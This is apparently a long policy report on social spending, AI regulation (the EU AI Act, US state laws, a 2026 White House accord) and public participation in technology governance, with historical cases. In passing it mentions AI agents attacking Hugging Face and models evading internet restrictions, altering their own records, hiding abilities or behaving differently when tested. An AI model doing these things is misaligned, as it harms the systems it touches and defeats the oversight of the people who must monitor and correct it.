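Lindert estimates in *Social spending and the welfare state* that Britain spent 2.0% of its national income on social programmes in 1830, mostly on relief for the poor, and 22.4% in 2010. Output per person grew more than tenfold over the same period, so spending per person rose more than a hundredfold after adjusting for prices. No country spent as much as 20% of its income this way before the 1960s. Private charity had not made up the difference, since it almost always came to less than 1% of national income. Some countries have gained much less. India spent about 2.3% in 2010, similar to Britain's share in the 1820s.

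Britain's share fell from 2.7% in 1820 to 1.1% in 1840, while the handloom weavers were sinking into poverty, and Parliament cut poor relief sharply in 1834. Few of the people who needed relief could vote. Our World in Data's *The Rise Of Social Spending (1880-1930)* describes a study of that period which found that democracy did more than rising incomes to increase social spending. Voters can still put pressure on governments. Concern about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to voter surveys mentioned by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

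Existing programmes can also help with unforeseen problems. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, point out that England's old Poor Law was meant for bad harvests but ended up supporting people who had lost work to machines. American disability insurance likewise grew as factory jobs disappeared, which the legislators of 1935 had not intended.

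Modern governments can act quickly when they have good records. In March 2020 Britain promised to pay most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them during the pandemic. Employers could claim a month later because tax records already showed who worked where and for how much. By early May the scheme covered almost nine million jobs. In 1830 Parliament had a census every ten years and no regular unemployment figures. By contrast, the payroll data on young workers that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues published in August 2026 ran up to June.

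The pandemic scheme suited a temporary shock, because most of the jobs were expected to return. If AI takes over a job for good, paying someone to wait for it only delays the search for another. Most social spending also goes to purposes other than supporting people who lose their jobs. In 2010, health care and old-age benefits made up about three fifths of Britain's social spending, while labour-market programmes such as unemployment benefit received 0.8% of national income. A clerk who loses her job at 45 is still decades from a pension, though housing and family benefits help some people without jobs.

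Paying for more support could be difficult too. Rich countries raise about half their tax revenue from income tax and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages. If wages fell while profits rose, governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help, unless they taxed profits more heavily.

Education is another advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than it was. Britain's public spending on it rose from 0.7% of national income in 1910 to 5.6% in 2010. Schooling helped farmers' children find office work, which is the kind of work AI now does best.

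Kishtainy argues that governments have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century but are leaving most decisions about AI's direction to companies. Governments could, for instance, pay for AI that helps teachers and nurses give more individual attention, which might create work for people as well as remove it.

### Could AI help societies adapt?

AI might help people draft laws and find new work for those it displaces, which a power loom could not do. It could also forecast which jobs employers are about to cut, speed up medical research or read thousands of documents for a small regulator. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the American government is already revamping the website America.gov around a chatbot that directs people to public services.

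This help may not arrive in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow adoption apply strongly to governments, which have old computer systems and strict purchasing rules, and make decisions that can ruin someone's life. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it finishes training. A ministry that takes three years to approve a system for matching displaced workers with jobs may be using a 2026 model in the 2029 labour market.

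AI will not necessarily serve the people who need help. A system that predicts where layoffs will cause hardship can also predict where people will protest, and a government could use the forecasts to send retraining money or police. Even well-meant automation can do harm on a large scale. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared benefit claims with average income calculated from yearly tax records. People with irregular earnings wrongly appeared to have been overpaid, and the government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Better AI might have avoided this crude averaging, but it would not have made the government listen to the people who complained.

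AI seems most likely to help where officials can easily check its answers and the people affected can appeal. Many useful tasks meet these conditions, such as translating forms or finding relevant passages in company records, but most decisions about who should bear the burden of the transition do not.

### How quickly have lawmakers responded?

By one measure, lawmakers have responded to AI much faster than to earlier technologies. The table shows how long lawmakers took to adopt rules that officials could enforce through inspections, orders or fines.

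| Technology | Starting point | Enforceable rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, Britain | Arkwright's patent, 1769 | Factory Act, 1833 | 64 years |
| Steamboats, United States | First successful commercial service, 1807 | Steamboat Act, 1852 | 45 years |
| Cars, United States | Ford Model T, 1908 | Federal vehicle safety law, 1966 | 58 years |
| General-purpose AI, European Union | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Powers over model providers, August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |

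The choice of starting points makes the gap for AI look somewhat too short. ChatGPT popularized existing technology, whereas Arkwright patented his machine before it was widely used in factories. If the count for AI began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, the gap would be 14 years, which is still much shorter than the others.

The European rules are also fairly strong. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

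The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and finally order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The office also has an early-warning system that no nineteenth-century regulator had, with a panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

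The office started using its powers within a month. In late August it demanded training summaries from more than 30 companies that had not published them, and it questioned other developers about safety (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed afterwards.

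Checking the answers will be harder, since testing a company's claims about a model may take experts months. The unit responsible had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That seems generous beside the four inspectors who covered thousands of British mills after 1833, since only a few companies build the most advanced models, but a mill inspector could see a child working at a machine. Uuk reports that campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November to warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations independently.

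Lawmakers have delayed other parts of the Act. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loans (Euronews, 2025). Most of these rules were postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements, which made compliance harder than expected. This is a reasonable excuse, because companies can hardly follow unfinished standards. But an applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2027 will have less protection than the original law promised.

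The same amendments banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Commission began investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, over such images. This suggests that lawmakers move faster when a harm is easy to see and define.

### American states and the White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, so several states have passed their own. California's law on the most advanced models took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. On the same day, Illinois began requiring employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and banned uses that discriminate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of advanced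 models to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

California and New York mainly require companies to disclose information, which is weaker than the EU's power to take a model off the market. State AI laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

Trump's approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company can therefore choose its auditor, and no official can fine it for ignoring the audit's findings.

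The accord came quickly, less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The text allows for the possibility that these measures will later become law (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Steamboat regulation developed in a similar way, but Congress took 14 years to replace its weak law with a strong one.

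### The Collingridge dilemma

Lawmakers who act early may regulate the wrong thing. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. Once they know, businesses and habits depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. Few people in 1910 could have foreseen how cars would reshape cities, and by 1960 millions of Americans lived in suburbs they could hardly leave without a car.

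The AI Act has run into both problems. The Commission's April 2021 proposal included no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared. Employers can keep building their hiring around AI until the high-risk duties apply, and by then changing it will cost more.

Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI worsens the Collingridge dilemma because it changes rapidly, its workings are opaque, and it spreads across many sectors where one failure can cause others. Even developers are very unsure about its future risks and uses, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. By the time regulators finish studying a model, companies may have replaced it. Even at METR's older, slower estimate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI can do would have grown about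 80-fold between ChatGPT's release and the start of European enforcement.

Rapid progress has less effect on how hard AI is to change. A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter it for every user overnight, as OpenAI did when it made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, while no government could rebuild the suburbs that quickly. If adoption stays slow, lawmakers may also have years to act before hospitals or courts depend on AI.

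Models that anyone can download are the main exception. Nobody can recall the copies, so the best time to stop a dangerous release is before anyone has seen its effects.

One way to cope with the dilemma is to write rules that officials can revise. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As algorithms become more efficient, a growing number of capable models will fall below that threshold, but the Commission can change it, or designate models below it as posing systemic risk, without a new Act. This flexibility is useful only if the Commission's staff understand the models well enough to use it.

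### Has capacity grown as fast as the task?

Rich countries probably have enough capacity to handle a transition as slow as electrification, but they do not always choose to use it. The United States had unemployment insurance, public schools, detailed statistics and universal suffrage when Chinese imports closed its factories, yet the hardest-hit places were still worse off in 2019. Vickers and Ziebarth similarly say that the country failed to respond to the changes that computers brought.

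Governments' capacity has not kept up with the faster transition that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Governments could raise benefits within months, but they would struggle to find new work for millions of people or to check models that change several times a year. Hiring more people to check models would be cheap. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. At €150,000 each, they would cost €24 million a year, less than 0.3% of the largest fine the AI Office could impose on Alphabet. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them because AI companies want to hire the same experts, and 2030 may be too late if AI is doing most of its own research by then.

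## Why give the public a say, and in which decisions?

If the EU hires more experts to check AI models, they will be able to measure how often a model breaks its rules. But they can't work out from their training what rate is acceptable, because that depends on how much people value what the model does and how much danger they will accept in return. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, similarly argues in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* (2025) that experts can say what is possible, but the public has to deliberate about what is desirable.

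Supporters of public participation give four main arguments for it. These are largely independent, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

### The case for participation

One argument is that people should have a say in the risks they bear. Someone who never uses a chatbot could still lose money when AI agents attack a bank, or die if developers lose control of a much more capable system. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) write in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it imposes burdens on people who cannot reasonably avoid them, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting those people.

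If the public had no say, a company might accept a risk that the public would refuse. Suppose a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, probably none of them among the company's staff, while the company would keep most of the profit. But the people at risk don't all have to decide directly. Airline passengers don't vote on aircraft design, and most are content to rely on a regulator that answers to an elected government. Foreigners and future generations also bear the risk, but no national vote includes them.

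The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom Ovadya and colleagues cite, argues that varied groups can also make better decisions. People with similar training tend to overlook the same things, while people with different lives notice different harms and think of different options. People who had lived on casual work could have warned the officials behind Australia's Robodebt scheme that casual workers' pay varies from week to week.

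Variety can help even with simple estimates. Suppose AI will eliminate 20% of the jobs in a town. Three experts who use the same model all guess 30%, which is 10 points too high. A nurse, a driver and a shopkeeper guess 5%, 15% and 45%. Their guesses are off by 15 points on average, but the average of their guesses is about 22%, because their errors mostly cancel. This works only if people err in different directions. If all three had watched the same frightening film about AI, they might all have guessed too high.

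Public pressure can also offset the interests of companies and officials. A lenient rule may be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, while an ordinary citizen gains little from spending a month fighting it, so companies lobby and most citizens don't. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, writes that the negotiations over the EU's AI Act largely excluded civil society. Officials have their own reasons to be lenient with companies, such as wanting economic growth before an election. Campaigns helped win shorter hours for children in British mills. If AI makes workers easy to replace, votes and campaigns may be most of the leverage people have left.

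The last argument is that a public mandate makes difficult choices easier to sustain. A government that slows AI down will hear complaints from investors, firms that want better tools and perhaps patients waiting for new medicines. It can hold out longer if voters have clearly asked for the delay, and its successor will find the policy harder to reverse. A mandate might also reassure rivals. In the earlier example of two companies that would both prefer to slow down, a public commitment that raised each one's confidence in the other from 60% to 70% would stop them racing. A mandate would probably do less to reassure China, whose leaders have seen how quickly American policy can change after an election.

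### The Statement on Superintelligence

One prominent proposal would make public support a formal condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American think tank, released the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift the ban only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and when there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as different as Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasts the statement with the 2023 appeal for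 a temporary pause.

The signatories do not define buy-in. It might require anything from a narrow majority in one country to a worldwide vote. Until somebody specifies how to measure support, opponents of superintelligence can always claim there is too little.

### What people think about AI

Americans are much less hopeful about AI than the people who work on it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. It found that 73% of the experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to have a good effect on "how people do their jobs" over the next 20 years. Commentators often report this as AI being good for jobs, as The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* did in 2026, but the question was not about how many jobs there will be. On the number of jobs the gap was smaller,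 with 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expecting fewer.

Pew's experts were people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, so they did not necessarily know much about labour markets. Their views also differed by gender and workplace. Of the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the United States, compared with only 36% of the women. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. A panel of experts could therefore reach different conclusions depending on who chose its members.

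The public and the experts agreed more closely about regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

Newer polls show wide support for slower development. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. According to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

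The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days after those interviews ended, offered American adults four options for what AI companies should do. The largest group, 47%, wanted them to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

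Some of this concern may fade, because both polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI agents and warnings from the companies' leaders. But two years earlier Pew had already found that most people worried about weak regulation, and people outside the United States are worried too. In a November 2026 survey of 1,800 Russian adults by Russian Field and Naked Science, 59% said fears of losing control of AI were justified. Aktuálně.cz's *Skoro třetina lidí očekává, že se AI obrátí proti lidstvu* reports that 31% of 512 Czech adults surveyed expected AI to escape human control and act against people, though about three quarters of the pessimists used AI.

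Voting already gives people in democracies a limited way to act on such views, though some critics think it is participation enough. Voters choose between parties that differ on dozens of subjects, and 39% of the Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. The winners also cannot learn from an election how much risk voters would accept, or what they would give up to reduce it.

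### Why a poll answer is not a considered judgement

They don't learn this from polls either, partly because the results depend heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a few weeks later, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Both results can be right, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a risk without thinking it high. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in the second poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally.

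Campaigners can read too much into such numbers. FLI's own poll found that 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development of AI. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 95% would also include people who had no opinion or wanted only modest rules.

People answering a poll have a few seconds to think and lose nothing by answering carelessly. If they answer that AI is developing "too fast", they don't say how much slower it should develop or what they would give up for the delay. Someone who wants a slowdown might reconsider on hearing that foreign companies would carry on, and someone content with the present pace might change their mind after reading METR's report on the July attack. A considered judgement is one a person still holds after weighing the evidence, the best opposing arguments and the trade-offs.

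Ter-Minassian distinguishes broad participation, such as votes, surveys and public comments, from deliberation, in which a smaller group meets experts and debates before deciding. Deliberation comes closer to a considered judgement, but the rest of the country has not heard the same evidence and may reject the result. A small group is also an imprecise sample. If organisers drew 150 people purely at random, the share holding a given view at the start could easily differ from the national share by 8 percentage points. A vote of 80 to 70 would therefore be weak evidence of what the whole country would decide after the same discussions.

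### Objections to participation

Assemblies are slow. If an assembly took six months and the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, AI would be handling tasks almost three times as long by the time it reported. No assembly could have responded to the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in days. But people's views about acceptable risk don't go out of date with each new model, so an assembly can set limits that others apply later. It should define those limits by the harm a model could do, because limits written for this year's models would soon be obsolete.

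Much of the subject is also too technical for a vote. The philosopher of science Étienne Klein, whom Ter-Minassian cites, stresses that scientists establish facts by testing them, whatever most people believe. A public vote therefore can't settle whether a model is hiding its abilities, but the public can still be asked how strong the evidence of safety must be before a company releases the model. Juries of untrained people already weigh technical evidence, such as DNA in murder trials.

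The objection is harder to answer where experts disagree, as they do about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Citizens won't settle after a week of briefings what specialists can't, and whoever chooses the specialists who brief them can influence the outcome. Some members of France's citizens' convention on climate felt that experts were steering them. But someone has to choose how cautious to be while the experts disagree, and technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a special right to make that choice for everyone else.

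Some facts must stay secret, including instructions for making a biological weapon and details of how a company trains its models. People can decide how much risk of a biological attack to accept without knowing how to make the weapon, and parliaments already let a few members see secrets on behalf of the rest. But the people who hold the secrets usually choose what to withhold, as OpenAI could with METR's report. An assembly would need someone independent, with full access, to confirm that its briefing left out nothing important.

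National borders are a harder problem. A French assembly can't order an American company to stop training a model. The EU can shut the company out of its market, but that has less effect on models the company trains and uses only at home. The American public could do much more, because most of the leading companies are American. But if only Americans had a say, about 96% of the world's people would have none in decisions that might affect them just as much. Public participation doesn't solve this problem, but neither does an expert regulator, whose powers stop at the same border.

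Participants can be manipulated, especially now that AI can out-persuade champion debaters. Someone could flood an online consultation with invented comments, or target the members of an assembly, who are far fewer than the voters in an election. But lobbyists can't know who will sit in an assembly until the organisers draw the names, whereas they can lobby a minister for years. The organisers may be a bigger danger than the lobbyists, because whoever picks the question and the witnesses can shape the answer. Chwalisz raises this problem with exercises that AI companies run. The company sets the agenda and doesn't have to follow the advice, and some exercises have filtered out people who know little about AI.

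Finally, the public may choose badly. Ter-Minassian says popular ideas about AI are distorted by both exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism. Frightened voters could block something very valuable. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year, a ban that delayed it by one year would cause 100,000 deaths. The victims would be hard to identify, so politicians might pay little attention to them. Supporters of participation can answer that voters can lift a mistaken ban but cannot undo a catastrophe. That justifies some extra caution, but not unlimited caution, because deaths caused by delay cannot be undone either. If every restriction had an expiry date, someone would at least have to make the case for renewing it.

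### Which tasks suit the public?

These objections apply much more to some decisions than to others. The table sorts tasks by whether they mainly require values or technical skill, and by how quickly they must be done.

| Task | Who should lead | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and the level of acceptable risk | The public | The answer depends on values, and there is time to think |
| Fixing the limits of emergency powers in advance | The public, with advice from officials and engineers | Officials can then act quickly without inventing powers for themselves |
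| Finding out what caused an incident | Technical investigators | The work needs speed, specialised skills and sometimes secret information |
| Responding to an emergency | Officials, within the limits already set | Delay could make the damage worse |
| Reviewing how companies and officials behaved | The public, using the investigators' findings | People should not be the only judges of their own conduct |

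Emergency powers are the easiest of these to neglect, because they seem unnecessary until an emergency starts, and by then there is no time to debate them. For instance, an assembly could agree beforehand that officials may shut down a data centre for two weeks but may not search everyone's private messages to find out who is responsible.

The division is not exact. When engineers choose which dangers to test for, they also judge which dangers matter, so the public should be able to question that choice. Public reviewers, in turn, cannot judge conduct well unless investigators have established the facts well.

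### How much power should the public have?

Ovadya and colleagues use "Democracy Levels" from 0 to 5 to grade how much power an authority, such as a company or regulator, hands over to the public. The scale is inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The researchers illustrate it with rules about AI persuasion, while the table applies it to deciding when a company must stop training a model.

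| Level | Power of the public process | Rule for stopping a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes the rule alone |
| 1 | It informs the decision | An assembly makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| 2 | It produces a decision that applies by default | An assembly writes the rule, which the company can change or veto only by a procedure it fixed in advance |
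| 3 | It makes a binding decision | The company must follow the assembly's rule if that is feasible and legal |
| 4 | It starts automatically and is binding | A new assembly meets whenever a company plans a run ten times larger than the last |
| 5 | It also controls how and when the public decides | Public bodies, which check one another, decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

A binding decision can do more damage if its makers were badly informed, so a higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking for example whether participants represent the population, understand the issue and can resist manipulation. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public.

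An assembly writing the rule on training runs would first need engineers to explain what an alarm can detect, such as a model getting past its internet restrictions or altering its own records. Suppose the engineers estimate that 10 in every 1,000 runs are dangerous. A sensitive alarm would stop 9 of those 10, but also 50 of the 990 safe runs. A less sensitive alarm would stop 5 dangerous runs and 10 safe ones.

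The sensitive alarm therefore catches four more dangerous runs but causes 40 more needless stops, or ten for each additional dangerous run it catches. If a stop costs $20 million, catching each additional dangerous run costs $200 million. That would be an absurd price for preventing a few leaked passwords but a low one for preventing an attack on hundreds of hospitals. Engineers can estimate the numbers, but they have no special authority to say which price is worth paying. They would also have to admit how uncertain the numbers are, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The assembly might reasonably ask for the sensitive alarm until the estimates improve.

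The assembly would then decide who may order a stop after an alarm, and how long the stop may last. The company might have to stop at once, and a regulator might be able to extend the stop to two weeks on its own authority. A longer stop would require published reasons, and restarting would require approval from engineers outside the company. If AI kept improving at its recent pace, the length of tasks that a rival's systems could do would grow by about 8% in those two weeks if the rival kept working. The assembly should know this before it chooses the limit. After an alarm, a second public panel could check whether the company stopped when it should have and whether the regulator stayed within its powers.

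Level 2 seems a sensible place to start, because nobody has much experience of writing such rules with the public. A regulator could veto a rule that engineers found unworkable, but would have to follow the agreed procedure and explain the veto. If the process worked well, the government could make later decisions binding. This would require a law, because a company that had only promised to obey could abandon the rule as soon as a rival pulled ahead.

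## What has public participation in technology decisions achieved?

People without technical training have helped decide how biologists could work with altered genes, whether British farmers should grow genetically modified crops, and where American companies can build data centres. Some of their conclusions became law within months, while others went into reports that officials or companies were free to ignore. So far no public assembly has written a binding rule for training AI.

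### Recombinant DNA: a scientists' meeting and a citizens' board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the altered bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria new kinds of resistance, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

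About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The organisers invited mostly molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and journalists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that the meeting was about the conditions under which research should proceed, not whether it should. The scientists agreed to resume most of it, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued guidelines based largely on their conclusions. The guidelines bound scientists funded by the NIH but not private companies.

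That same summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own inquiry. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for experiments at P3, the second-strictest of four containment levels. It had announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article and called hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 to stop experiments at the two strictest levels for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and it later extended the moratorium by three more.

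The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents from different parts of the city for a review board, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse, two doctors and a nun from a Catholic hospital. In his letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the people who disagreed, and he thought few of them had an open mind. He asked the board whether research at the P3 level could harm public health in Cambridge, and let it hire consultants and request documents from Harvard and MIT.

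The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. Its members agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra local precautions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed with the board's work.

The council did not have to follow the board's advice. But Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that in February 1977 the council voted down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted all eight of the board's recommendations. The new ordinance banned experiments at the strictest level and set up a five-member committee to oversee the rest.

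The city's rules hindered some scientists' work. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed, and Harvard's biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready. The city also accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and by the following spring its oversight committee had too few members to do its job.

The biotechnology company Biogen discovered the mistake in 1980 when it asked to open a laboratory in Cambridge. It wanted the rules restored because it preferred strict rules it could plan around to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. Another company, the Genetics Institute, had to abandon a site in nearby Somerville, which had no rules and where 200 residents turned up to question its plans. Scheffler argues that local rules helped the Boston area become the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research.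 The rules may have contributed little, since the companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but they clearly did not drive the industry away.

Local people also raised dangers that the scientists at Asilomar had not discussed. When Biogen applied, the reconvened review board found that many nearby homes relied on leaky wooden sewer pipes over a century old, so bacteria washed down a laboratory sink could have ended up in someone's basement. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer.

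### GM crops in Britain and climate policy in France

In 2003 the British government paid for "GM Nation?", a national debate open to anyone about whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Over six weeks, people held about 675 meetings and sent in nearly 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited 77 people without strong views for small discussion groups. These people became more worried as they learned more, though they saw possible benefits for medicine and poor countries.

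The forms misrepresented national opinion because people who felt strongly were the most likely to send one. A separate survey found that 36% of the public opposed GM food, 13% supported it and most of the rest were undecided. The discussion groups had less of this bias, but 77 people are too few to represent a country.

The government had promised only to take the debate into account. In March 2004 it approved one type of GM maize in principle and rejected GM beet and oilseed rape, relying mainly on farm trials that had measured harm to wildlife. Bayer, which had developed the maize, withdrew it within weeks, complaining about the conditions of the approval. British farmers did not grow GM crops commercially in the next two decades, but it is hard to credit the debate with this. Supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own products because customers did not want them.

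President Macron made a much stronger promise to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, when he said he would pass its proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. The organisers drew 150 people by lot, using quotas to match the population by age, sex, education, occupation and region. The members' task was to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice".

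The members met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Some of the proposals were bold, such as making serious environmental destruction a crime, but the members voted down a plan to cut the working week to 28 hours.

Macron rejected three proposals straight away, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened many others. The members wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the August 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes.

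The government claimed to have carried out about 100 of the proposals wholly or partly, while the environmental news site Reporterre calculated in March 2021 that it had taken up only about 10% unchanged. When the members met again that year, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Even so, these 150 people chosen by lot had more influence on French law than most citizens ever do.

### What came of the first AI exercises

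AI companies started running their own exercises in 2023, and governments have tried a few as well. The table covers the best-known early ones.

| Exercise | Who took part | Question | Conclusion | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults matched to the population by age, sex, income and region, then screened for some familiarity with AI | What rules should a chatbot follow? | Broad agreement, with more stress on impartiality and accessibility than in Anthropic's own rules | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules |
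| OpenAI's democratic inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams picked by OpenAI from nearly 1,000 applicants | How could the public help set rules for AI? | Ten prototypes, some using AI to find common ground | OpenAI formed a team to continue the work |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people sampled in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How should chatbots behave? | They may seem human and remember past conversations if users know about it | Meta published the results and held more forums |
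| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | What should the European Union want from AI? | Use it, but keep people in control and teach the public about it | The panel reported to the Belgian government |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, found by sending texts to 200,000 random phone numbers | How should Taiwan deal with fraudulent online adverts? | Platforms should check who advertisers are and share liability for losses | Parliament passed a law on online fraud four months later |

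In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, let participants propose rules for an AI model and vote on one another's. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, about respecting people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude models, but did not adopt the whole set.

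OpenAI returned to the idea in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers and compared their judgements with its own written rules. It changed some of the rules that conflicted with those judgements and kept others. The Collective Intelligence Project repeatedly surveys about 1,000 people across dozens of countries about AI. Late in 2025, a deliberation laboratory at Stanford University ran a joint forum for several companies, asking people in India and the United States how much AI agents should do without permission. These exercises include people from more countries than any national vote, but none gives participants power over a company.

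Taiwan's assembly is the only case in the table that led to a law. The digital ministry was already tackling adverts that used AI to fake celebrity endorsements, so the assembly helped with a decision that officials were about to make. The government might have passed a similar law anyway, but most participants supported strict duties for large foreign platforms, which probably made it easier for ministers to stand up to the platforms.

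### Can AI help more people deliberate?

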